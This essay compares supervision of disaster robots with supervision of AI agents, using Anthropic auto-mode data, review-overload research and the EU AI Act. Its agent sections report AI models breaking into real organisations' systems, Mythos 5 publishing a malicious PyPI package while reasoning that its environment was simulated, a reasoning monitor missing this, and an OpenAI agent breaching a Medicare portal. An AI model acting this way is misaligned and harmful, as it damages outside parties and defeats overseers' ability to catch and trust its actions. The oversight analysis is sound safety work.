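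Autonomy also lets the operator spend less time steering and more time checking detections, which was the slowest part of the directed missions. This benefit comes from both the robots' independence and the person's judgement. Autonomy might also let one person supervise more robots, although a larger team would send more detections to check.

The arguments for more autonomy are strong for exploration, where a wrong turn usually only wastes time. They are weaker when a robot's action could hurt someone or destroy the only way in. A robot that opens the wrong valve can't make up for it by exploring another branch. Software faults can also last, just as fixes do, and repeat the same error on every robot in a team.

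Bainbridge's warning about operators who rarely have to step in would also apply to supervisors of more reliable robots. An alarm could help if the software recognised that a robot was stuck, but one operator in the trial had no way of knowing that a robot's motor had failed until he checked on the robot and saw that it had not moved.

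## What did successful missions do differently?

The crew at the German chemical plant succeeded without any robot autonomy to rely on. In Lichtenfeld and colleagues' step-by-step account, much of the important work happened before the robot moved.

### A valve beside an explosive reactor

Two weeks after a fire in November 2024, a damaged reactor at the plant turned out to contain a highly explosive gas. Production stopped, and people had to stay about 200 metres away. Engineers wanted to feed in an inert gas to reduce the risk, which required turning a valve next to the reactor by at least 45 degrees. Turning it was dangerous because a condensate sensitive to friction and shock might have formed inside. The robot could also cause an explosion by bumping into something or dropping a tool.

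The crew chose a Telemax Hybrid, a tracked robot with an arm, because the other available robots were too large and heavy. The staircase was too narrow for it to drive up easily, but it was small enough to carry. Lichtenfeld and colleagues also write that nobody could enter the building, and they don't explain how anyone could then have carried the robot upstairs. If people did carry it, using the robot did not keep everyone out of danger.

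The operators first practised on a similar valve in another building. The valve was 1.5 metres above the floor, and they placed the robot about a metre away from it because the reactor and debris would probably keep it that far back. The robot could reach the valve by raising itself on its flippers, but it might have tipped over, so the company's locksmith shop built an arm extension ending in a loop of fairly stiff metal rope. The crew marked the tip with yellow tape to make it visible in poor light and fixed the tool firmly to the gripper so it wouldn't fall.

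The loop made the job easier because a lever moves along an arc. If a rigid gripper pulls the end of a lever of length *L* in a straight line through an angle *θ*, its path strays from the arc by up to

*L*(1 − cos(*θ*/2))

When a 20-centimetre lever turns 45 degrees, its tip follows an arc that departs from a straight line by up to 1.5 centimetres, and a gripper holding it would also have to rotate with the lever. An operator working from camera pictures would find it hard to follow the arc exactly, and any error would strain the valve or the arm. A loop can slide and bend, so the operator doesn't have to match the lever's motion exactly.

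Two radio relays on nearby roofs connected the robot to its operators, who worked from a raised position outside the safety radius. They had video from the front, the rear and the gripper, and a display of the arm's position. The member of the plant's crisis team helped them recognise the reactor, and the robot reached it in about ten minutes. Debris and pipes got in the way of the arm, but the loop turned the lever.

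The crew had planned to fly a drone inside the building for a second view of the robot, but gave up because the radio signal did not get through the walls. They used another drone to read a flowmeter from outside, which confirmed that the inert gas was flowing. The robot's camera could show that the lever had turned, but not that gas was flowing, because a blocked pipe would have looked the same. At Hurricane Ian, by contrast, pilots seem to have assumed the pictures were fine because the flight path was correct.

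Lichtenfeld and colleagues conclude that the mission likely helped prevent significant damage. Feuerwehr Dortmund's *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025) briefly mentions what appears to be the same mission, at a chemical factory in Leverkusen. The report supports the basic facts, but it is not an independent assessment of how well the mission went, because the Dortmund fire service works closely with the organisations involved.

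### Why the autonomy stayed behind

Kevin Daun, a robotics researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told the Darmstädter Echo (2019) that his group was building autonomous robots because cables tangle and thick walls limit radio control. Five years later, when the group sent a robot behind thick walls, the robot had to operate without its autonomy, partly because of the walls.

The group's add-on module had a laser scanner, depth and thermal cameras, and its own computers. Its autonomy was meant to reduce the need for a radio link, but it required a better link than teleoperation did. Although the software ran on the robot, the operators needed Wi-Fi to see its maps and give it instructions, and the building's steel-reinforced brick walls weakened the signal. The manufacturer's radio could reach the robot through the relays, but it carried only basic video and commands and did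 not work with the module.

The module was also unsealed, as research hardware often is, because sealed hardware takes longer to modify. Removing it looks like the right decision, since conditions at the plant damaged even the robot's own seals and tracks.

In easier conditions, the group's robots could do much more by themselves. emergenCITY's *Best autonomous radiation mapping of a nuclear power plant* describes a contest in which Darmstadt and the German Rescue Robotics Center used two cooperating ground robots.

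The chemical plant mission probably lost little time for lack of autonomy. Lichtenfeld and colleagues think automatic driving to a chosen point would have been particularly useful, because they already knew where the reactor was. But it could have saved at most ten minutes, surely less than the crew spent on rehearsing and building the tool. They also concede that research software can't guarantee reliable operation. A person driving slowly may have been safer than experimental navigation next to a reactor that a knock might set off.

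A 3D map and a warning before the robot tipped over would have been more clearly useful, because they would have informed the operators without taking control. Lichtenfeld and colleagues suggest cheap "disposable" sensor modules that a team could accept losing. Even without a link, the modules could at least record the building for later study.

### Berlin, Erftstadt and Essen

The German Rescue Robotics Center is a non-profit association in Dortmund that connects researchers, emergency services and industry. In *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments by the German Rescue Robotics Center*, Surmann, Daun and colleagues describe three missions by the center's task force, each with a different problem.

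| Mission | Task | Main problem | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin factory fire, February 2021 | Record the hall inside and out for investigators | The radio link kept failing as a drone flew in | Moved the pilots to a neighbouring roof |
| Erftstadt flood, July 2021 | Map the area and watch for further collapse | No power or internet, and responders unfamiliar with robots | Processed data in its own vehicle and suggested flights |
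| Essen apartment fire, February 2022 | Inspect burned flats and help find the cause | Wi-Fi to the ground robot worked only part of the time | Used a second radio and an outside view from a drone |

In Berlin, contaminated firefighting water up to 30 centimetres deep ruled out ground robots. *Deployment of Aerial Robots after a major fire of an industrial hall* (Surmann, Slomma and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team first flew over the hall for 12 minutes and made a 3D model from 167 pictures. They measured the roof hatches in the model and found that a drone could fit through. The model did not prepare them for metal bent by the fire, which made some openings too narrow.

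Getting out would be harder than getting in, because the drone's camera could not look up. A second pilot kept another drone above the opening and used its camera to help guide the first one through. The pilots began next to their vehicle on the ground, with several layers of concrete and steel between them and the drone inside, and the link kept dropping out. They had expected this and switched off the automatic return to the launch point. The drone got out safely, but the pilots abandoned the attempt.

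The signal from the roof of the neighbouring hall no longer had to pass through the concrete and steel, and the link held. But when the second drone came too close to the lower one, the air from its propellers made the lower one unstable. The team limited the risk by flying only 1.5 metres into the hall, where the drone took 26 pictures in about a minute and combined them into a panorama.

For openings that were too small for the drone, the pilots lowered a panoramic camera into the hall on a 1.5-metre rope. That way, the drone would still be outside if the camera hit something. The pictures were worse, with about an eighth as many pixels for the same view and a lot of blur from the swinging rope. Software reduced roughly 36,000 video frames to a little over 200 useful ones.

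The emergency services then had trouble finding what they needed in the 3D model of the interior. The team built them a viewer for moving from one panorama to the next, as in Google Street View, and delivered it three days after the mission. This delay was acceptable for planning the demolition and finding the cause of the fire, but would have been too long for a search.

The Erftstadt mission was more urgent, because people were missing and floodwater had washed away houses beside a gravel pit. The team mapped the area on two consecutive days and found that the water had fallen by about 40 centimetres. They worried that the ground would give way without water pressing against it, and the emergency crews moved back 100 metres. The heights that consumer drones get from satellite positioning can be wrong by metres, so the 40-centimetre measurement depended on how well the team lined up the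 two models. Moving back still seems sensible, given the danger of a collapse.

heise online's *Deutsches Rettungsrobotik-Zentrum offiziell eröffnet* (2021) reports that ground and underwater robots were also on site but stayed unused. Surmann and Daun's team attribute the decision not to use the ground robot to the responders' lack of experience. The commander had to judge whether it would help or just get in the way. Many of the drone flights took place because the researchers suggested them. A commander who doesn't know what a robot can do can't ask for it, however well it works.

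In Essen, small drones with panoramic cameras could examine five flats in four and a half minutes. The next day, a ground robot took 165 minutes to examine four flats, but it also produced laser maps. The crew had walked through the stable parts of the building beforehand and noted hazards such as loose rubble and wire mesh from burned sofas.

The Essen robot had some of the aids the chemical plant mission lacked. A 3D map with a model of the robot in it helped the operator judge gaps, but only when the Wi-Fi worked, which was about 70% of the time. If this estimate applies to all three inspections, the operator drove without the map for about 50 minutes. The manufacturer's radio was more reliable and kept the robot under control. The crew did not use automatic driving because they were unsure how the software would handle loose ground.

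### One safety officer per robot

The center has held realistic exercises with firefighters every six months since 2018. A typical exercise uses two drones and three ground robots, lasts about half an hour, and simulates a collapsed building or an industrial accident. The main task is usually reconnaissance, but some exercises have included closing a valve.

The team has at least 14 members for five robots, with an operator and a safety officer for each robot and at least four people to command and support them. Murphy and Burke's formula would give 11 if each robot had one payload. The extra people mostly connect the crews to the commander and to one another, which the formula does not cover.

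Real missions have used smaller teams. When two robots work together, a "camera copilot" watches the second robot's video and guides the main operator. A safety officer watches the ground robot from a distance. In Essen, staff could see the robot for most of its work on the first floor and stayed in radio contact with the operator. The second floor was too unsafe for staff, so a drone outside provided the view. At the chemical plant, nobody could stand close enough to watch the robot, and the drone meant to watch it could not fly inside.

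Surmann and colleagues say the Essen mission was efficient because the firefighters and researchers had learned one another's procedures in the exercises. They also found that commanders who had seen the robots in exercises were more likely to request the task force. The exercises may have caused this, or commanders who already liked robots may have been more willing to take part. Chiou and colleagues cite the center as an example of researchers and responders learning from each other.

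### Two churches in Amatrice

An earlier mission in Italy used similar methods. A magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Amatrice on 24 August 2016, and the fire corps asked the EU-funded research project TRADR to survey two medieval churches that were too dangerous to enter. Ten researchers arrived within 48 hours with two ground robots and three drones. *Deployment of Ground and Aerial Robots in Earthquake-Struck Amatrice in Italy* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Freda and colleagues) describes the ten-hour operation on 1 September.

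At each church, a drone first inspected the door that the ground robots might use up close. The team sent both robots into San Francesco, where the operators could not see them directly. One robot filmed the other so the second could manoeuvre in a tight space over a weak link. At Sant'Agostino, the team looked at the entrance and decided the risk was too high.

The only way into Sant'Agostino was a narrow hole in the roof. One drone flew in while the other two filmed it from outside, and an assistant watched their video and gave the pilot instructions. The flight took 25 minutes, and the drone came out undamaged. The team made more flights and runs in one day than its predecessor had made in three days at Mirandola.

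The fire corps used the resulting 3D models to design protective steel structures for the churches, and no firefighter had to risk being inside during an aftershock. The ground robots' contribution is less clear. One spent four hours in San Francesco, but the team published its report before it had finished processing the ground robots' data.

### How much do these practices explain?

The chemical plant mission combined five practices that might explain its success: rehearsal, an expert beside the operator, an independent check of the outcome, tolerance for error, and a willingness to abort. The published accounts of the other missions mention only some of them.

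| Mission | Rehearsal | Expert beside operator | Check of the outcome | Tolerance for error | Decision to stop or hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | The task itself, on a similar valve | Plant's crisis team | Flowmeter | Rope loop | Indoor drone flight |
| Berlin | Flights through windows | None reported | Panoramas viewed on site | Camera on a rope | First flight into the hall |
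| Erftstadt | General exercises | None reported | None reported | None reported | Ground robot unused |
| Essen | General exercises and system checks | None reported | None reported | Second radio | No automatic driving |
| Amatrice | None reported | None reported | None reported | Views from other drones | No ground robots in one church |

Every team limited what it did in some way, though in Erftstadt this was because of inexperience as much as caution. Most also had some protection against mistakes. But only the chemical plant crew is known to have had an expert on the site beside the operators, or to have checked the result with a separate instrument. Other crews may have done these things without reporting them.

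The missions are also not independent, so a practice that keeps appearing may be one group's habit. Hartmut Surmann flew the drone into the church in Amatrice and later led the reports on the three missions in Berlin, Erftstadt and Essen. Robert Grafe of the German Rescue Robotics Center co-wrote accounts of all four German missions.

Five successes would be weak evidence even without this problem. If they were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, since five missions in a row would then succeed about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). But the teams chose which missions to publish, so the sample isn't random. The press also favors successes. For example, *Nature-inspired 'vine robot' reaches where firefighters cannot after battery facility blaze* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that an inflatable robot inspected a burned battery facility in South Korea.

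We can't tell whether a practice helps without knowing how often failed missions also used it, and some did. Quince's developers tested its radio at a similar plant and its operators practised in a laboratory, but TEPCO still lost the robot. The squads at Hurricane Ian had all trained or deployed within the previous year, yet four of their missions failed terminally. Rehearsal helped the crew in Germany, who copied the valve's height and distance, but it may help only with the difficulties it reproduces.

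Time could also explain some of the success. The Berlin police asked for help 11 days after the fire, and the team in Amatrice started work eight days after the earthquake. Neither team was racing to reach survivors. The crew at the chemical plant wasn't either, although the danger there was urgent. At the World Trade Center, a crew had about two minutes to deliver a picture, which was too little time to get a new tool from a locksmith. A team with more time can rehearse more, but it can also rest, wait for better weather and choose equipment more carefully.

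The evidence is better where a crew changed one thing during a mission. In Berlin, the same team flew into the same hall from two positions and lost the link from only one of them. The rehearsal at the chemical plant also had a traceable effect, because it revealed the danger of tipping while the crew still had time to build a tool.

The flowmeter check did nothing to open the valve, but it would have kept the crew from declaring the reactor safe if the gas had not been flowing.

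## Which lessons carry over to supervising AI agents?

The crew at the chemical plant could check a flowmeter to see whether gas was flowing, but someone supervising an AI agent often has only the agent's own account of its work. Supervising an agent is otherwise much like supervising a robot, but the failures may differ, so each lesson from robots needs its own evidence that it applies to agents.

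Much of that evidence comes from Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic in which an agent writes and runs software on the user's computer. These data mostly concern programming, and Anthropic is measuring its own product. The data provide fairly direct evidence of unnoticed errors, and a study of another company provides fairly direct evidence of overload. The evidence on situation awareness and takeovers is partial, and the lessons about lost contact still rest mostly on analogy.

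### Do people notice a dangerous command?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the most direct test of whether people catch an agent's dangerous commands. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with an agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, a classifier that allows or blocks actions without asking the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

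Anthropic reports the totals and the cases where only one of the two caught the command. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two checks together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the people added almost nothing. People caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently also the hardest for people to recognise, much as the same hot debris probably disabled both robots at the World Trade Center.

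Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. This fits Bainbridge's warning about people who watch for rare events. But unless Anthropic chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The 13.6% figure is not a good estimate of what developers do in their own projects. The testers had less reason to be careful because they had no code of their own to lose, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

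In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show how well they supervise, because if 97% of the commands are fine, a perfect supervisor would also approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely, though the plans may also be worse than the commands. Still, it seems better to ask users about plans, because a plan comes before any damage and users know what they want better than they know what a command does.

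Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Italian firefighters, by contrast, took control back from their robot after five metres. This may be because the robot drove more slowly than a person would have, whereas an agent works faster than a person can read.

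Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the task, and an AI model graded the harm.

### More code than people can check

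*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it is merged.

The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and review changed in three ways.

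| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

If the percentages cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed increased about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). The number with a written comment increased by only about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39), not much more than the number of reviewers did. He et al. found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

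Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful work, much as fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage, has a limit that adding robots doesn't raise. Robots that need help have to wait for it, but the company let many changes go ahead without human review, so the overload led more to a lack of attention than to delay.

Overload is therefore well documented in this company, but harm from it is not. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have been good enough to maintain quality. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, so faults could increase without more reversals if fewer people read the code carefully. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and later maintenance problems.

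The study also does not give a safe number of agents per person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that about one in a thousand of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median was about 45 seconds. If a user needs five minutes to check a 45-minute stretch, the fan-out formula predicts that she can keep ten agents busy, but neither study measured how many errors a person misses as she adds agents.

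### Agents that misjudged where they were

The operator of a ground robot can lose track of the robot's surroundings. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which AI agents themselves misjudged their surroundings, or at least wrote as if they did. Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computer and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

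In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

Anthropic then restarted the model from several points in the record, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies that saw single pieces of the evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to judge that the system was real.

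The model's failure may be worse than poor situation awareness. An operator who reports a victim in the wrong room wants to know the right one, so a better map helps her. But Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever justified continuing, and more information might not do much to correct that.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name was similar to the fictional one's. This model did go ahead significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mistakes that look the same can therefore need different remedies.

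The people in charge also mistakenly thought the tests were isolated, and their first explanation relied too much on what the models had written. Anthropic published that explanation on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 test runs, but wrote in September that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. An automated monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have made a similar mistake. In Anthropic's tests, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on reasoning that indicated no real harm was happening.

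This problem has no close equivalent in the robot record, because a robot's camera footage can show too little but doesn't come with an argument for the wrong interpretation. The nearest lesson is from the World Trade Center, where firefighters who later watched the tape found remains that the original searchers had missed. A reviewer who has not followed the agent's reasoning may likewise see more in the raw evidence. The results from the other copies of Mythos 5 support this, although seven runs in four incidents can't show how often human supervisors are misled.

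### A working record that nobody was reading

Quince's operators knew at once that they had lost their robot, but OpenAI took weeks to discover what one of its agents had done in June 2026. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

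| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the responsible agency saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |

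OpenAI discovered the incident after 54 days and took another 29 to tell anyone in the government. Live monitoring could have removed up to 54 days of that 83-day delay. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timeliness and method of the disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with a deadline. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have shortened the first 54 days.

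The review also criticises the government, whose procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for identifying a new kind of incident. As a result, the wider implications got attention late. In Murphy's terms, the conditions were off-normal.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information, so the direct harm seems to have been small. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures. In another case that year, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, during a test of their hacking ability. The Jerusalem Post reports that the intrusion lasted for days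 and that OpenAI noticed it only well after the threat had been contained.

These cases are evidence of missing supervision rather than a lost link, since the records existed but nobody read them in time. The closest case to lost contact is the fourth of Anthropic's incidents. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, could not, and then broke into outside systems. This resembles the case of the CERBERUS robot that could not give up without its supervisor's permission. An agent should probably have a reliable way to end a task and report why, but a single case that Anthropic has examined only briefly is weak evidence for this.

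None of this evidence measures what agents do when they lose the connection to their supervisor. The lessons from Quince, such as having a second link and deciding in advance what to do if the connection fails, therefore apply to agents only by analogy. But these precautions take little effort, so weak evidence may be enough to justify them.

### When do people step in?

Anthropic's data on autonomy show that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it.)

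Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and intervening. The interpretation is plausible, and the shift resembles the move from teleoperation to supervisory control. But a person who has already approved each step has less reason to interrupt, and experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction. The counts do not show whether interruptions came at the right moment or how many bad actions went uninterrupted.

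The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these probably came from impatience, which also led operators in the Brisbane robot trial to take over. An AI model classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

Agents can also ask for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This would reduce the load on a supervisor who can't watch everything, provided the agent recognises when it needs help. However, Mythos 5 did not stop during the PyPI incident, even though it had good reason to.

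A person may also have to take over at a bad time. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user then has to judge an unusually difficult session that she may not have been following. Bainbridge warned about such handovers in industrial plants, but nobody seems to have measured them here. An experiment could compare users who return to a blocked session with users who watched it from the start.

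Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, so its view deserves some suspicion, but its experiment with the testers supports that view. The results are weak evidence for removing human review entirely, because the testers answered a stream of mostly harmless requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that others depend on.

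### What is different about software agents?

Watching an AI agent is less effective when the agent works quickly. If it runs 30 commands a minute and a person needs ten seconds to judge each one, she is 24 commands behind after the first minute. A single command can also do a lot of damage. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that tried to shut down programs across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which its computers run software) and to delete AI training in progress on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands before they ran. A person who noticed them a few seconds later might have been too late, whereas the operator of a slow ground robot can often still stop it.

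Hundreds of copies of an agent can make the same mistake at once. They are likely to share the same weaknesses, so one copy is an unreliable check on another. But developers can also investigate a failure by restarting copies from earlier points. Quince's operators couldn't repeat its climb up the stairs under the same conditions to measure how often its cable would fail. In one of the incidents, an internal Anthropic model identified its surroundings as real and stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so the first result may have been luck.

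Software agents leave much fuller records than disaster robots, but people can't read them all. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That result depends partly on the judgement of Claude, the kind of system under investigation.

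Many actions in software are reversible. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. But if irreversible actions occurred at random at that rate, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one, and a task with 500 would have a 98% chance. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, though, so many tasks will have none and some will have several. Supervisors could save their attention for the kinds of work where irreversible actions are common.

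A test of an agent may also reveal less than a test of a robot. The practice valve in Germany was useful because the robot's arm worked the same way in rehearsal as it did beside the reactor. Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI incident and found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better in a real system, or they might justify harmful actions there by calling it simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

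Another difference is that a ground robot is usually safe once stopped, but an AI agent, like a drone, may not be. An agent that stops halfway through a change can leave two systems with contradictory information, and people may keep using both.

### Can people do what Article 14 expects?

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists what the overseer must be able to do, where appropriate and proportionate.

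| The overseer should be able to | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect problems | Hard when the failure is quiet, as with the tilted cameras at Hurricane Ian |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | Awareness may not be enough, and few of the studies test it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Possible with the right expertise and access to the original data |
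| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Realistic when there is time and the action is reversible |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Easier for most ground robots than for half-finished software changes |

The law's wording about a safe state is better than a simple demand for a stop button because it makes the developer responsible for what happens after someone presses the button. Its weakness is that a developer can give people the means to detect errors without showing that they do detect them. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could read every dangerous command and had a button to reject it. Regulators could ask developers to measure how often people catch errors under realistic conditions, including after many harmless cases.

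For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. Adding a second person helps less than one might expect if both are inattentive. If each caught 13.6% of errors independently, together they would catch about 25%. People could catch a much higher share of errors when verifying one face, because that is a different task from approving commands, but two people who see the same picture may make the same mistake.

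The duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit decisions and parts of critical infrastructure, so they would usually not cover an ordinary coding assistant. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have covered the agents in the two incident reports.

The Act's duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Developers therefore have time to test whether their overseers can do what the law expects.

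### An agent cut off while restoring a hospital

In an invented example, a cyberattack has shut down a hospital's computers, and the wards are working on paper. An AI agent is restoring the patient records while a supervisor elsewhere approves each stage. The agent has loaded last night's backup and is adding the changes staff made between then and the attack. The supervisor's connection fails when the agent is 60% of the way through.

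The responses available to a robot that loses its link all have rough equivalents.

| Robot's response | Agent's equivalent | Risk in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | Freeze immediately | The records contain some of the day's changes but not others |
| Retrace its path | Undo the current step | The agent may not be able to undo messages it has already sent |
| Return directly | Restore an earlier copy of the whole system | Anything entered since that copy disappears |
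| Continue the task | Finish without approval | The agent may reconnect an infected computer |
| Drop a relay | Reach a person by another route | The person who answers may not know the situation |

If the agent freezes partway through restoring the records, they may include a new prescription but not an allergy note written an hour later. While the wards are still on paper, this only causes delay, but once they have access to the restored records, a nurse could give a patient a dangerous drug. So whether stopping is safe depends on the order of the work, which people decide before the connection fails. The wards should stay on paper until the records are complete and someone has checked them.

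Database software can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. An agent that loses contact can then finish or cancel the current transaction and stop at a known point. Each transaction should keep related entries together, such as a patient's prescriptions and allergies. Canceling a transaction can't recall an order that has already reached the pharmacy, so the agent should not send orders until the supervisor has approved the restored records.

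Should the agent start the next batch by itself? Suppose waiting for the connection would take *W* minutes, continuing has a probability *q* of causing an error the supervisor would have caught, and repairing that error would take *L* minutes. If only time matters, continuing is better when

*qL* < *W*

If the wait is 30 minutes and a repair takes 12 hours, the agent should continue only if its chance of error, *q*, is below about 4%. The threshold rises to 50% if the wait is six hours. The agent doesn't know how long the connection will be down and may underestimate *q*, so the hospital and the supervisor should agree beforehand which steps the agent may take alone and for how long.

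The formula is not enough to decide when to put the wards back on the computer, because an error there could injure someone. Waiting is also risky, since staff make mistakes on paper too. Someone at the hospital needs the authority and information to decide without the remote supervisor, and should be able to stop the agent locally even if nobody outside can reach it.

The Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to rely on instructions alone. An agent that finds half the hospital's network missing might write that it must be in an exercise and carry on. The hospital's own systems should enforce the limits, for example by giving the agent access that expires unless the supervisor renews it. But access that expires in the middle of a batch leaves the work half-finished, so the system should let the agent complete or cancel that batch and then block the next one.

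When the connection returns, the supervisor needs to know which batches are complete, which the agent cancelled, and what else it did while she was away. The agent's summary is a useful start, but she should compare it with a record the agent did not write. The pharmacy's own list of the day's prescriptions could serve the same purpose as the flowmeter at the chemical plant.

The hospital can rehearse all this by disconnecting the supervisor during a practice restoration on a copy of the system. The agent might recognise the exercise and behave unusually well or badly. The rehearsal would still test whether the database survives an interruption and whether the staff know whom to call, because neither depends on whether the agent recognises the exercise.
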